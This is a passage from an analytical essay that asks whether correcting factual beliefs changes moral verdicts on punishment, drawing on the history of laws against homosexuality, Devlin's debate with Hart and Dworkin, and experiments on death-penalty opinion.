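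Bentham then noticed that England was putting men to death for sodomy while the penalty for maiming someone was still only a fine and simple imprisonment. Legislators who cared about harm would have started with the more obvious injuries. He inferred that their real motive was antipathy, and that people move easily from physical disgust at an act to wanting others punished for it. His own theory obliged him to count their disgust as a kind of pain, and therefore as some reason to punish. But he thought the disgust rested on prejudice and that argument could reduce it. If dislike alone were enough to justify punishment, he said, nobody could object to the Spanish burning Moors.

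Bentham shared the disgust, calling the taste "preposterous" and the practice an abomination, but he could not find a reason to punish anyone for it. The facts changed his verdict because he already believed that only pleasure and pain mattered. Someone who thought that sodomites deserved to die could have accepted every fact in the essay and still supported hanging them. In any case, the essay could not have changed many minds, because Bentham did not publish it. According to *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*, the book on morals and legislation that he did publish never mentions the subject.

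### Illness

By the twentieth century, doctors were more likely to call homosexuality a disease than a cause of national ruin. According to *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in the first edition of its diagnostic manual in 1952, then reclassified it as a "sexual deviation" in 1968.

Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist in Los Angeles, realised that few clinicians had examined homosexual men who were not patients, prisoners or soldiers in detention. For *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*, Hooker (1957) therefore studied thirty who were not in therapy. She found them with the help of the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, and matched each with a heterosexual man of similar age, IQ and education. All sixty took the Rorschach test, in which a clinician interprets what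 a person reports seeing in inkblots. Two experts rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted) without knowing who was homosexual. One gave a rating of 3 or better to 22 of the homosexual men and 23 of the heterosexual men. The other gave such ratings to 22 of the homosexual men and 19 of the heterosexual men.

Hooker next showed the experts the records in matched pairs and asked them to pick out the homosexual man in each. One expert chose correctly in 17 of the 30 pairs and the other in 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well as the better expert about 18 per cent of the time.

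Molldrem (2021), in *Beyond the Depathologization of Homosexuality*, calls Hooker's study a landmark, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. Hooker did not have a random sample, and she excluded five men from each group because they seemed considerably disturbed, so her results cannot show whether mental illness was equally common among homosexual and heterosexual men in general. They do count against the claim, quoted from a psychiatric report, that persistent homosexual behaviour in an adult is a symptom of "a severe emotional disorder". A critic could argue that the Rorschach is a poor measure of adjustment, since the two experts gave the same rating in only 19 of the 60 cases. But clinicians were using the same test to diagnose homosexuality, so those who trusted it could not easily dismiss the result.

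On 15 December 1973 the association's trustees voted to remove homosexuality from the manual. Some psychoanalysts objected, so the question went to the members, and 58 per cent of the 10,000 who voted supported the change, according to *The weight of harm*. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* attributes the decision not to any single discovery but to protests at the association's conventions from 1970 onwards, which started a debate among psychiatrists. Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, stresses that psychiatrists compared theories that treated homosexuality as a disease with theories that treated it as normal. These accounts are compatible, because the protests could have made psychiatrists look at evidence they had been ignoring.

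The psychiatrists also had to decide what a mental disorder was. Their committee concluded that disorders regularly cause distress or generally impair social functioning, and that homosexuality by itself does neither. Evidence like Hooker's can help to show whether gay men are distressed, but not whether a man who loses his job because his employer despises him has an impairment or the fault is the employer's. "Disorder" is therefore partly a covertly moral concept in Smyth's sense, and the vote was not purely a correction of fact.

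Illness is an odd reason to imprison someone, because people normally punish a man less if he is ill and cannot help what he does. The law also does not seem to have depended on the diagnosis. England and Wales legalised private acts between men over 21 in 1967, when psychiatrists still listed homosexuality as a deviation. Some American states kept their sodomy laws until the Supreme Court struck them down in 2003, thirty years after psychiatrists stopped listing it.

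### Corrupting the young

In 1954 the British government appointed a committee under Sir John Wolfenden to review the law on homosexual offences and prostitution. UK Parliament's *Wolfenden Report* says that the country was by then imprisoning more than a thousand men a year for homosexual acts. In September 1957 the committee recommended that homosexual behaviour between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime.

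The factual claim for keeping the law that most worried legislators was that men turned boys into homosexuals by seducing them. Police and legal witnesses told the committee that this was the decisive cause of homosexuality. The medical witnesses unanimously disagreed, and the committee found "no convincing evidence" for the claim. Hansard (1965) records Lord Arran reading this part of the committee's report aloud when he urged the House of Lords to change the law. He believed that homosexuals were born that way or became so in very early childhood. If anyone could prove that seduction changed a man permanently, he said, few of the Lords would support reform.

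Lord Pakenham had said something similar when he opened an earlier debate on the report. According to Hansard (1957), he told the Lords that he would oppose repeal if he thought it would appreciably increase homosexual conduct. Both men said that their verdict would change with the facts, which is good evidence that the belief about seduction mattered, at least to people who were undecided.

James Adair, a committee member who dissented from its main recommendation, relied on a claim that was harder to test. He thought that male lovers who lived together openly would have a "regrettable and pernicious effect" on young people in the district. He may have meant that more of them would become homosexual, and evidence could count against that. But he may also have meant that they would come to think such a life acceptable. He was probably right about that, but whether it would be a harm depends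 on whether such a life is acceptable.

The committee itself treated boys differently from girls. A man could legally have sex with a willing girl of 16, but the committee proposed up to five years in prison if he did the same with a youth under 21. Lafitte pointed out that any harm an older man might do to a youth's emotions and morals, he could also do to a girl's. Lafitte would have punished the abuse of authority over a young person of either sex. Disproving the claim about seduction evidently did not remove every difference it had seemed to justify.

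### Devlin against Wolfenden

The Wolfenden Committee's argument for reform combined a principle with the factual claim that private acts between men did no more damage to the public than adultery, fornication or sex between women, none of which was a crime. Lafitte says that the committee examined and rejected each argument to the contrary. The law also caused harm, since nearly half of the blackmail cases reported to the police involved homosexual acts, and a victim who complained might be put on trial himself.

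However, the committee called an argument about individual freedom decisive. It said that unless society meant to treat every sin as a crime, there must be a realm of private morality that is "not the law's business". Someone who accepts this can oppose the laws without showing that homosexual acts are good, or even harmless to the men themselves. Weeks, a historian of sexuality, traces the principle to John Stuart Mill, who held that the law may interfere in private life only to prevent harm to others.

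Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked the principle in a lecture to the British Academy in March 1959. Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, began with the existing law. A man who kills someone at the victim's own request is guilty of murder, although he threatens nobody who wants to live. Devlin thought that the only explanation was that the law enforces a moral principle, the sanctity of life, on behalf of society as a whole. He then gave a general reason why it may do so:

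(a) A society cannot survive without a shared morality.

(b) If people are free to break with that morality, it may weaken until the society falls apart.

(c) A society may use the criminal law against whatever threatens its existence.

(d) So there is no kind of immorality, however private, that the law must always leave alone.

Devlin compared immorality to treason. Nobody tries to define a sphere of private treason that the state may not enter, and he thought it equally mistaken to define a sphere of private vice. One man who gets drunk at home every night may harm only himself, but if half the population did it, society would suffer. Devlin would identify a society's morality by asking what any twelve people on a jury could agree on after discussion. He did not expect them to reason their way to it, because he thought society's judgments came from common sense and feeling.

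Conclusion (d) does not require a legislature to punish anyone. Devlin added that the law should allow as much freedom as is consistent with the integrity of society, respect privacy where it can, and punish nothing that people are able to tolerate. He thought deep and genuine disgust was a good sign that they had reached the limit of their tolerance. If the British, thinking calmly, regarded homosexuality as "a vice so abominable that its mere presence is an offence", he did not see how anyone could deny them the right to eradicate it. *The Judge and Wolfenden*, in The Spectator, doubted that abhorrence alone, however genuine, could justify outlawing an act, and asked what anyone was doing to stop society from disintegrating through pride or sloth.

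Devlin supposed that moral standards stayed the same while people's tolerance of immorality changed from one generation to the next. On this view, a country could stop imprisoning gay men without learning any new fact about them or thinking any better of what they did. For example, Devlin himself signed a letter to *The Times* in May 1965 supporting the Wolfenden Committee's proposal, although he still objected to its principle.

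### Hart asks for evidence, and Dworkin examines the disgust

Premises (a) and (b) are factual claims, and H. L. A. Hart, the professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, asked what evidence there was for them. In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), he granted that a society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence and dishonesty, but it does not follow that abandoning any particular part of its morality will make it collapse. Hart knew of no reputable historian who thought that tolerating unusual sexual behaviour caused societies to collapse. He said that Devlin's claim, as a statement of fact, deserved no more respect than Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes.

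The comparison is a little unfair to both Justinian, who may have been blaming the earthquakes on blasphemers, and Devlin, who was not predicting any particular collapse. In a later note to the lecture, Devlin explained that he did not think every breach of shared morality threatened society, any more than every subversive act does. He claimed only that immorality was the kind of thing that could threaten it. But that claim is too weak to support much punishment, because almost any widespread habit could threaten a society in some circumstances.

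Hart also noticed that Devlin sometimes seemed to identify a society with its morality. If a society is its shared moral ideas, it ceases to exist as soon as those ideas change, and Devlin's claim becomes true by definition. But the disintegration he warns about need not then involve disorder, poverty or anything else that people fear. Hart thought a change in sexual morality was more like a peaceful change of constitution than the violent overthrow of a government. He also suggested that the law might reject consent as a defence to murder in order to protect people from themselves, rather than to enforce morality.

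In "Lord Devlin and the Enforcement of Morals" (1966), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was willing to suppose that a community's moral convictions should count for something when it makes laws, but he denied that everything people say against homosexuality is a moral conviction. Suppose a man says that homosexuality is immoral and we ask him why. If he says that homosexuals are not real men, Dworkin would call that prejudice. If he says that they make him sick, he is only reporting a feeling. He may make the factual claim that homosexual acts weaken the body, as Montesquieu thought, but that claim is so implausible that he could not have accepted it by the standards of evidence he uses elsewhere. If he is only repeating what everyone around him thinks, he has no position of his own. Dworkin concluded that a legislator who hears of a public consensus should find out how much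 of it survives such questions before acting on it.

A stated reason for punishment can fail because it is factually wrong or because it is not the person's real reason. Bentham suspected that the stated reasons for punishing sodomy were not the real ones. If a man says that homosexuality weakens the body, learns that it does not, and then says that it destroys the family, his factual claims were probably post hoc rationalisations, and correcting them one by one would not change his verdict.

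Someone could still pass Dworkin's test with a sincere moral objection to homosexual acts that does not depend on prejudice, a feeling or a foolish claim of fact. To show that this objection does not justify prison, the reformer needs the Wolfenden Committee's principle about private life. Hart's demand for evidence is relevant only if the objector agrees that a law must prevent harm.

### Objections that do not depend on harm

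Many religious opponents of homosexual acts have never relied on claims about earthquakes or falling birth rates. Pakenham told the Lords that Christians must regard all sexual intercourse outside marriage, whether between a man and a woman or between two men, as a grievous sin and "a rejection of the will of God". The speaker who followed Arran in 1965 argued that homosexual acts are always wrong because they misuse organs whose right use is intercourse between husband and wife.

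John Finnis, a Catholic legal philosopher, gave a fuller version of this argument in "Law, Morality, and 'Sexual Orientation'" (1994). He holds that marriage is good in itself, and that a husband and wife make it real in their bodies through intercourse of the kind that can produce children. He thinks no other sexual act can make marriage real in this way, so people who perform other acts use their bodies merely to get certain feelings, even if they love each other. He says the same of masturbation and of sex with contraceptives. Stephen Macedo, a liberal critic, objects that an infertile married couple cannot produce children either, and that two men can also have what makes that couple's sex valuable. Finnis answers that the couple still perform an act of the reproductive kind. Learning more about biology will not resolve this dispute, because both sides know which acts produce children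 and disagree about why that matters.

The word "unnatural" raises a similar problem. Arran argued that whatever people freely do is natural to them, and Bentham asked what the word could mean if as many men preferred their own sex as the opposite one. These replies would work against someone who meant that homosexuality was rare or that animals avoided it. But Finnis means that the acts do not serve a human good. That is a moral claim, and evidence of how many people or animals engage in the acts cannot refute it.

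Religious beliefs can also be factual, since whether God exists and whether he has forbidden something are questions of fact. A believer who lost her faith might well give up the verdict that rested on it. But evidence about the health of gay men or the stability of families would not affect a belief about God's will. *Laws Governing Homosexual Conduct* (1983), by the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong, quotes a correspondent who gave both kinds of reason, saying that reform would "help to disintegrate families" and then citing Genesis, Matthew and Corinthians. Disproving the first claim would not affect the scriptural argument. The commission also heard from people who thought that Hong Kong was a Confucian society whose government should set the moral tone by law. It still recommended changing the law, under which consenting men then faced life imprisonment.

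People could believe that homosexual acts were wrong without supporting prison sentences for them. In 1957 the Church of England's Assembly approved the Wolfenden Committee's principles and its proposals on homosexuality by 155 votes to 138. A Roman Catholic advisory committee had told Wolfenden that penal sanctions were not justified for private sexual sins between responsible adults. Hansard's *Homosexual Offences and Prostitution* records the Archbishop of Canterbury arguing that the State should act only for the general good, for instance to protect people who need protection. The speaker in 1965 who called homosexual acts always wrong supported Arran's motion, arguing that adultery can ruin a whole family and is not a crime. Finnis also would not punish consenting adults for what they do in private, though he thinks the state may discourage it.

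These people stopped believing that homosexual conduct should be punished, or had never believed it, but still thought the conduct was wrong. They were persuaded partly by facts about blackmail and policing and partly by the view that the law should not punish every sin, and neither reason depended on correcting a mistake about homosexuality.

### What changed people's minds

Survey results suggest that the law in Britain changed well before most people stopped disapproving. In the British Social Attitudes survey of 1983, sixteen years after the reform, only 17 per cent of people said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all". The figure fell to 11 per cent in 1987 and then rose to 67 per cent by 2022.

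The fall in acceptance came during the AIDS epidemic, when newspapers gave heavy coverage to a deadly disease that many people associated with gay men. A factual belief about harm seems to have affected a moral judgment, although the disease may also have given people an excuse to express a dislike they already had. Acceptance can also fall without new evidence of harm. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 64 per cent in 2023 and was still there in 2025. No such evidence appeared in 2023, and most of the decline was among Republicans, so politics is a more likely cause.

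Part of the long rise in acceptance of homosexuality came from younger generations replacing older ones. Arran told the Lords that his father would have been horrified by his motion and that his grown-up sons saw nothing wrong with it. But replacement is too slow to account for the whole change. Dawn Baunach (2012) found that most of the increase in American support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds.

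Knowing someone gay appears to be one reason they did. People who have gay friends are more accepting, but that could be because gay people confide in those who already accept them. Daniel DellaPosta (2018) addressed part of this problem by using data from repeated interviews with the same Americans between 2006 and 2010. Those who knew a gay person at the start became more accepting than similar people who did not. This result does not show what they learned. A woman who discovers that her nephew is gay may correct a factual mistake, such as the belief that gay men are dangerous to children. Or she may never have believed that, and simply find that she now minds what happens to him, which is closer to the widening of sympathy that Westermarck described.

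The effect of beliefs about the causes of homosexuality is easier to isolate. In surveys, Americans who think that people are born gay are much more likely to support gay rights, and Arran plainly expected the Lords to reason in the same way. Elizabeth Suhay and Jeremiah Garretson (2018) tested whether the belief leads to the support in an experiment that gave some people information about scientific research on the origins of sexual orientation. The information changed people's beliefs about the causes somewhat but had little effect on their support for gay rights. The correlation in surveys may therefore arise largely because people who already support gay rights find the biological explanation appealing.

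The result is less surprising given that whether something is inborn or chosen does not settle whether it should be punished. A man born with a violent temper may still deserve punishment for an assault, and nobody should be imprisoned for choosing to become a Methodist. An inborn cause could at most excuse homosexual acts, and people who see nothing wrong with those acts do not think they need an excuse. The speaker who followed Arran also doubted that the causes of homosexuality could settle the matter. He thought that the causes varied and that some people were less to blame for their acts than others, but that moral responsibility was still relevant.

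### Laws that are still being made

By late 2025, about 65 countries still criminalized consensual sex between people of the same sex, and several had recently introduced or restored such laws. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 prescribes life imprisonment, and death in some cases it calls aggravated. Its supporters said that adults were recruiting children into homosexuality, a claim close to what the police witnesses told the Wolfenden Committee. Iraq's parliament passed a law in 2024 with sentences of ten to fifteen years, and its sponsors spoke of protecting society from moral depravity, as Devlin might have. Burkina Faso criminalized homosexual acts for the first time in September 2025. In Trinidad and Tobago, the Court of Appeal restored a colonial law in March 2025 without making any claim about harm. It held that the constitution protected the law from challenge and that only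 Parliament could repeal it.

Courts elsewhere struck down such laws, in Namibia in 2024 and in Saint Lucia in 2025. The Namibian judges asked Hart's question: what threat did a gay man pose to society, and whom was the law protecting from him? They also held, on a principle close to Dworkin's, that a majority's disapproval could not justify making him a criminal. The judges needed both. Without the principle, disapproval alone would have been enough to keep the law, but the principle would not have been enough to decide the case if the government had produced evidence of a real threat.

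Factual error therefore explains part of this change, but less than it explains of the change over witches. False claims about seduction and social collapse made reform harder, and some legislators would have voted differently if they had believed them. But the older claims about disaster, weakness and population mostly accompanied a condemnation that people already held for other reasons, and when one claim failed, another replaced it. In Britain, prison sentences for private acts between adults ended while most people still thought the acts wrong. Enough legislators had to accept that an act could be wrong without being a matter for the law. The disapproval itself could fade only if many people also stopped treating their disgust, or an older view of what sex is for, as a reason to condemn anyone.

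## Does correcting the facts change the verdict?

Researchers can test whether people's verdicts on a punishment change with their factual beliefs by giving some people new information about it, giving others none, and comparing their verdicts. Bentham could not run this test on dead lawmakers, though he could ask whether those who burned sodomites to protect the population would also burn monks. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the death penalty in the United States, where supporters and opponents disagree about the facts as well as about what murderers deserve.

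### Cockroaches and murderers

Smyth expects that such corrections will usually fail. Suppose a man says that cockroaches are awful and ought to be exterminated. Asked why, he says that they spread disease. His answer fits into a valid argument: anything that spreads disease is awful and ought to be exterminated, and cockroaches spread disease, so they are awful and ought to be exterminated. But he may not have reached his view by that argument. Smyth thinks the man is probably disgusted by cockroaches and would keep his view even if we showed him good evidence that they don't spread disease. In that case, his claim about disease is a post hoc rationalisation.

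The philosopher Katia Vavova suggested that people might disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters, which is not a moral question. Smyth replies that we should each ask whether we would change our view if we learned that the other side was right about deterrence, and he is willing to bet that we would not. He thinks supporters are mostly moved by a desire for retribution and opponents probably by compassion, and that both often add arguments about deterrence afterwards.

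A footnote in Smyth's paper weakens the bet. He admits that an extreme belief, such as that a single execution would prevent all future violent crime, might change our minds, but he sets it aside because neither side believes it. But if a large enough effect would change someone's verdict, deterrence already matters to them, and it fails to decide their verdict only because they think the real effect is small. Some people in the past did hold extreme beliefs, as Bodin did about the danger of sparing witches.

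Smyth also estimates how many moral disagreements factual mistakes could explain. He starts from a claim by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Fredrik Björklund that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgments and factual reasoning only rarely does. For illustration, he supposes that intuition produces just 75 per cent. The chance that intuition produced both of two opposed beliefs is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, and the chance that factual beliefs produced both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent. Smyth infers that factual mistakes can definitively explain away only 6 per cent of moral disagreements.

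The multiplication is correct, but in about another 38 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), one belief came from intuition and the other from factual reasoning. Smyth says in a footnote that factual explanations will work for some of these. Suppose a woman opposes the death penalty because she thinks it does not deter, and her brother supports it because he is angry at murderers. If she is wrong about deterrence, correcting her will bring them into agreement. If she is right, she has no mistake to correct, and the facts will not change his mind. So on Smyth's figures, factual mistakes could explain from 6 to 44 per cent of disagreements.

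Multiplying the chances also assumes that how one person reached her view is independent of how her opponent reached his. That is doubtful, because some subjects, such as speed limits, lead both sides to calculate, while others provoke strong feelings in nearly everyone. Let *c* be the covariance, which measures how much the two sides' ways of judging tend to match. The proportion of pairs in which factual beliefs produce both views is then 0.0625 + *c*, and the proportion of mixed pairs is 0.375 − 2*c*. If opponents always reach their views in the same way, *c* is 0.1875, no pairs are mixed, and factual beliefs produce both views in 25 per cent of disagreements.

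The figure for intuition is a bigger problem. Other psychologists dispute Haidt's estimate, and even if it is right, a quick emotional judgment can still depend on a factual belief. A villager who is terrified of the old woman next door may want her dead without having reasoned his way to it, but his terror might pass if he stopped believing that she had killed his child. We therefore can't infer from the number of intuitive judgments how many would stay the same if people's factual beliefs were corrected.

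### Would people change sides over deterrence?

Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross had asked the public a version of Smyth's question decades earlier. In their survey of 500 people in northern California, published in 1983, about 59 per cent favoured the death penalty and 31 per cent opposed it. Respondents generally knew little about it, and said their attitude would stay the same if they were wrong about deterrence. They also tended to endorse every reason that favoured their own side. We would expect people who had based their positions on particular facts to be more selective.

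Watamura, Ioku and Mukai (2023), in *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists*, object to how the survey asked its questions. Respondents who have just said that they want retribution are unlikely to add that they would stop supporting the death penalty if it did not deter crime, while those who have just named deterrence are under pressure to say that they would.

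Opinion polls avoid this problem because respondents do not have to imagine being wrong. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the death penalty deterred murder fell from 62 per cent in 1985 to 32 per cent in 2011, but support fell only from just over 70 per cent to 61 per cent. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults in which 66 per cent favoured the death penalty for murder but only 39 per cent said that it deters serious crime. Even if everyone who believed in deterrence was a supporter, at least 27 per cent of adults, or about two in five supporters, favoured the penalty without saying that it deters. Evidence against deterrence could hardly change their minds.

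Beliefs that people want to keep can also be hard to correct. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies, one of which appeared to show that the penalty reduced murders and the other that it did not. The experimenters had invented both studies, and they swapped the research methods so that the one supporting deterrence for some students counted against it for others. Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. After reading the mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more favourable to the penalty, and opponents said they had become more hostile to it.

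Later research gives stronger support to the finding that people read evidence in favor of their own views than to the finding that it pushes them further apart. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) found that students who reported becoming more extreme generally showed no such change in their before-and-after ratings. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2018) improved the design by randomly assigning people different mixtures of evidence. They found no sign that evidence against people's views made them hold those views more strongly. People may therefore resist a correction without becoming more committed to their original view.

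### The Marshall hypothesis

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the United States Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as the states then applied it, though it allowed revised laws four years later. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the 1972 decision, but had to explain why it did not matter that many Americans supported the penalty in polls. He argued that they knew almost nothing about it, and that fully informed people would find it "shocking, unjust and unacceptable". He did not expect information to change the minds of those who mainly wanted retribution. Cochran, in *Marshall Hypotheses*, counts almost thirty published tests of these claims.

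Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar published an early study of whether information changes people's views on the death penalty in 1976. They interviewed 181 randomly chosen adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, and gave some of them essays to read. One essay argued that the death penalty does not deter, and another described its physical and psychological effects on prisoners. Support dropped, particularly after the essay on deterrence, but perhaps not by enough to create a majority against the penalty. In 1981, Vidmar and Tony Dittenhoffer reported a much larger change, with opposition rising from 33 to about 71 per cent among those who received information. However, their study had only 39 participants in total, all Canadian student volunteers.

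A semester-long course informs people more fully than a single essay, so Robert Bohm and his colleagues studied students who took one on the death penalty. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, found that the course led students to oppose the death penalty on some measures but not on others, and that knowledge had little effect on students whose support rested on retribution. Bohm also found that opinions tended to drift back in the years after the course. Marla Sandys found no such drift among 23 students about a year later.

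Other course studies differ on whether learning about the death penalty changes the minds of people who want retribution. *Can Information Change Public Opinion* (Cochran and Chamlin, 2005) found that students who learned more tended to turn against the death penalty, and that those who wanted retribution were no more resistant than the rest. *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion: The Marshall Hypotheses Revisited* (Lee, Bohm and Pazzani, 2014) compared a death-penalty class with another criminal justice class. Supporters in the death-penalty class became better informed but did not change their minds, whether they scored high or low on a measure of retribution.

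The most recent of these studies is *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* (Harmon, Falco and Taylor, 2022), which surveyed 122 students before and after a course and found that opposition to the death penalty grew with knowledge. Knowledge about cost, deterrence and the race of victims helped predict the change. The study had no comparison group, and students who choose such a course and spend months discussing the subject may change their minds for reasons other than the facts they learn.

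The correct facts are not always clear. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, complain that earlier researchers presumed there was one objective set of facts. In 2012, the National Research Council reviewed more than three decades of research on deterrence. Hands Off Cain's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* quotes its conclusion that existing studies "are not informative" about whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on homicide rates. An accurate essay would therefore say that nobody knows whether executions deter. A supporter of the death penalty who rejects an essay claiming that they don't is not necessarily refusing to accept the facts.

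Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019), in *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, compared two ways of arguing against the death penalty. Some of their 405 participants read statistics, including the finding that 88 per cent of experts reject the claim that it deters murder. Others read arguments that the usual reasons for the penalty conflict with other things people believe, such as that money should not decide who lives. Average agreement with three of those reasons, measured before and after on a seven-point scale, fell by 0.68 among people who read the statistics and by 0.25 among those who read the arguments. The statistics changed views about retribution less than views about deterrence and cost. Everyone read something against the penalty, so we don't know how much agreement would have changed among people who read nothing.

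In the same experiment, the belief that executing a murderer is cheaper than imprisoning him for life predicted overall support for the death penalty better than belief in deterrence or desire for revenge did. A likely explanation is that people who already support the death penalty find it easy to believe that it is cheap, since saving money seems unlikely to be most supporters' main reason for wanting murderers executed.

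Watamura and colleagues grouped supporters of the death penalty by their reasons before giving them any information. They surveyed 8,000 Japanese adults, of whom 44.5 per cent wanted to keep the penalty as retribution, 26.8 per cent as a deterrent and 12 per cent for other reasons. Two weeks later, they gave some of these supporters an essay arguing that the penalty does not deter, and others an essay about the police. The essay on deterrence made no significant difference to support. It had no more effect on supporters who had given reasons other than retribution, mostly deterrence, than on those who wanted retribution.

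Smyth would predict this if deterrence was a rationalisation. But the counterfactual test requires a change of belief, and the researchers did not check whether readers believed the essay. It presented American research, and some readers may have still thought that executions deter crime in Japan.

### Innocent people on death row

Information about wrongful convictions has often reduced support for the death penalty more than information about deterrence has. Eric Lambert and Alan Clarke (2001) found that an essay on innocence reduced American students' support, while one on deterrence did not. *Executing the Innocent* describes a drop among people at every level of support, many of whom probably wanted retribution. In a second Japanese experiment by Watamura and colleagues, supporters read about a man who spent nine years in custody after a false arrest. Support fell about as much among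 those who wanted retribution as among those who did not.

Error rates had less consistent effects. In a third experiment, telling supporters that 4.1 per cent of murder convictions were false reduced their support. In a fourth, the same figure was associated with more support. Among participants who did not want retribution, support was 75 per cent for those who saw the figure and 60 per cent for those who did not. Watamura and colleagues suggest that readers resented an attempt to persuade them, but this does not explain why the same statement had the opposite effect in the third experiment. The man's story may have worked because readers felt sorry for him rather than because they learned how often courts make mistakes. In all four experiments, people with more empathy for criminals supported the death penalty less.

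Real exonerations have also changed minds. George Ryan voted to restore the death penalty in Illinois when he was a legislator. By January 2000, when he was governor, the state had executed twelve people under the restored law and exonerated thirteen others on death row. Ryan halted executions, and three years later he emptied death row. Frank Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun (2008) found a similar pattern across the country. Newspapers began to pay much more attention to innocent prisoners in the 1990s, and this helped to explain the later fall in support for the death penalty and in death sentences, even after allowing for the falling murder rate.

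A man who thinks murderers deserve to die need not care whether executions deter anybody, but his own principle requires him to care whether the prisoner is a murderer, however angry he is. Marshall's exception for retributivists was therefore too broad, because they may ignore facts about what a punishment achieves and still respond to facts about who committed the crime.

A general risk of error is easier to accept than the execution of a particular prisoner known to be innocent. In the Pew survey, 73 per cent of Americans said there was some risk of executing an innocent person, and 66 per cent favoured the death penalty. At least 39 per cent, or about three in five supporters, must therefore have favoured it despite seeing some risk. Some may think the risk is tiny. Others may think it is serious but give more weight to punishing the guilty, and a more accurate estimate of the risk might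 not change their minds.

American support for the death penalty is at its lowest for more than half a century. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that 49 per cent favour it for convicted murderers, the first Gallup figure below half since 1971. *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026) adds that support was 80 per cent in 1994, and that Gallup questioned 1,200 adults after Tennessee tried and failed to execute Christa Pike. But support had fallen only three points in a year, too small a change in a poll of this size to show that the failed execution influenced anyone.

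Pew's figure of 66 per cent for the same year comes from a mostly online survey. When Pew ran online and telephone surveys side by side in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone, so the 66 per cent figure is not comparable with Gallup's long series of telephone polls.

A fall in support for the death penalty may not mean that people's principles have changed. The Rose Institute (2021) points out that someone who approves of the penalty in principle may tell a pollster that she opposes it because she is thinking of its cost, mistakes or discrimination. She could have learned about the courts without changing her view of what murderers deserve. However, fewer Americans now call the penalty morally acceptable. Gallup's figure was 63 per cent in 2001. It was 56 per cent in May 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, and 52 per cent in 2026, according to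 Hands Off Cain's *Gallup Poll*. Either some people's principles have also changed, or they are thinking of how courts actually work when they answer the moral question.

### Does the belief about harm come first?

Psychologists disagree in a similar way about moral judgment in general. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues emphasise informational assumptions, their term for beliefs about how the world works. In a 1991 study, Cecilia Wainryb asked young people about acts such as a father spanking his child for misbehaving. Those who accepted the spanking tended to think that it helps children learn. When she asked participants to suppose that the facts were different, most changed their judgments. Another 1991 study, by Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Wainryb, found that people who disagreed about abortion and homosexuality also made different assumptions, for instance about when life begins.

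Wainryb's study comes very close to the counterfactual test, and its result is what a factual explanation predicts. But spanking may be an easy case, since parents who spank usually do so to improve the child's behaviour. The study of abortion is harder to interpret because "when life begins" sounds biological but may be as covertly moral as "person". If so, it cannot supply a factual explanation.

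Haidt's best-known evidence points the other way. He and two colleagues told thirty students a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students condemned it. When some mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, an interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then admitted that they could not explain their verdict but kept it, a reaction Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. If someone keeps a verdict after every reason they gave for it has been ruled out, those reasons probably did not produce it.

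Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many readers of this story do not believe the sex was harmless. If the students didn't believe it either, the interviewer had removed the harm from the story but not from their beliefs. The Japanese essay on deterrence raises the same difficulty.

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein propose a rival theory in which people see harm even in supposedly harmless acts. They argue that we condemn an act to the extent that we perceive someone intentionally harming someone vulnerable, and that we perceive this quickly, without reasoning. If they are right, a judgment can be both intuitive and dependent on a belief, so Smyth's division of judgments into two kinds fails.

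Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, including Gray and Samuel Pratt, apply this theory to politics in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*. They argue that liberals and conservatives both want to protect the vulnerable but disagree about who is vulnerable. In one study, 932 Americans rated the vulnerability of targets such as coral reefs, transgender people, state troopers and God, and judged acts such as burning a Bible. The vulnerability ratings helped predict the moral judgments even after the researchers controlled for politics and general moral attitudes. But they explained only another 2 to 10 per cent of the variation, depending on the topic, which is less than the paper's title suggests.

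Womick and colleagues also tried to change people's beliefs. They gave 506 people a story about the head of an investment bank who hurries past a homeless man when he asks her for money. Participants who then wrote a few sentences about how she might be vulnerable rated the wrongness of her behaviour 3.85 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34 among those who wrote nothing. Those who wrote about the homeless man's vulnerability gave a rating of 4.38, almost the same as those who wrote nothing, perhaps because people already thought of him as very vulnerable.

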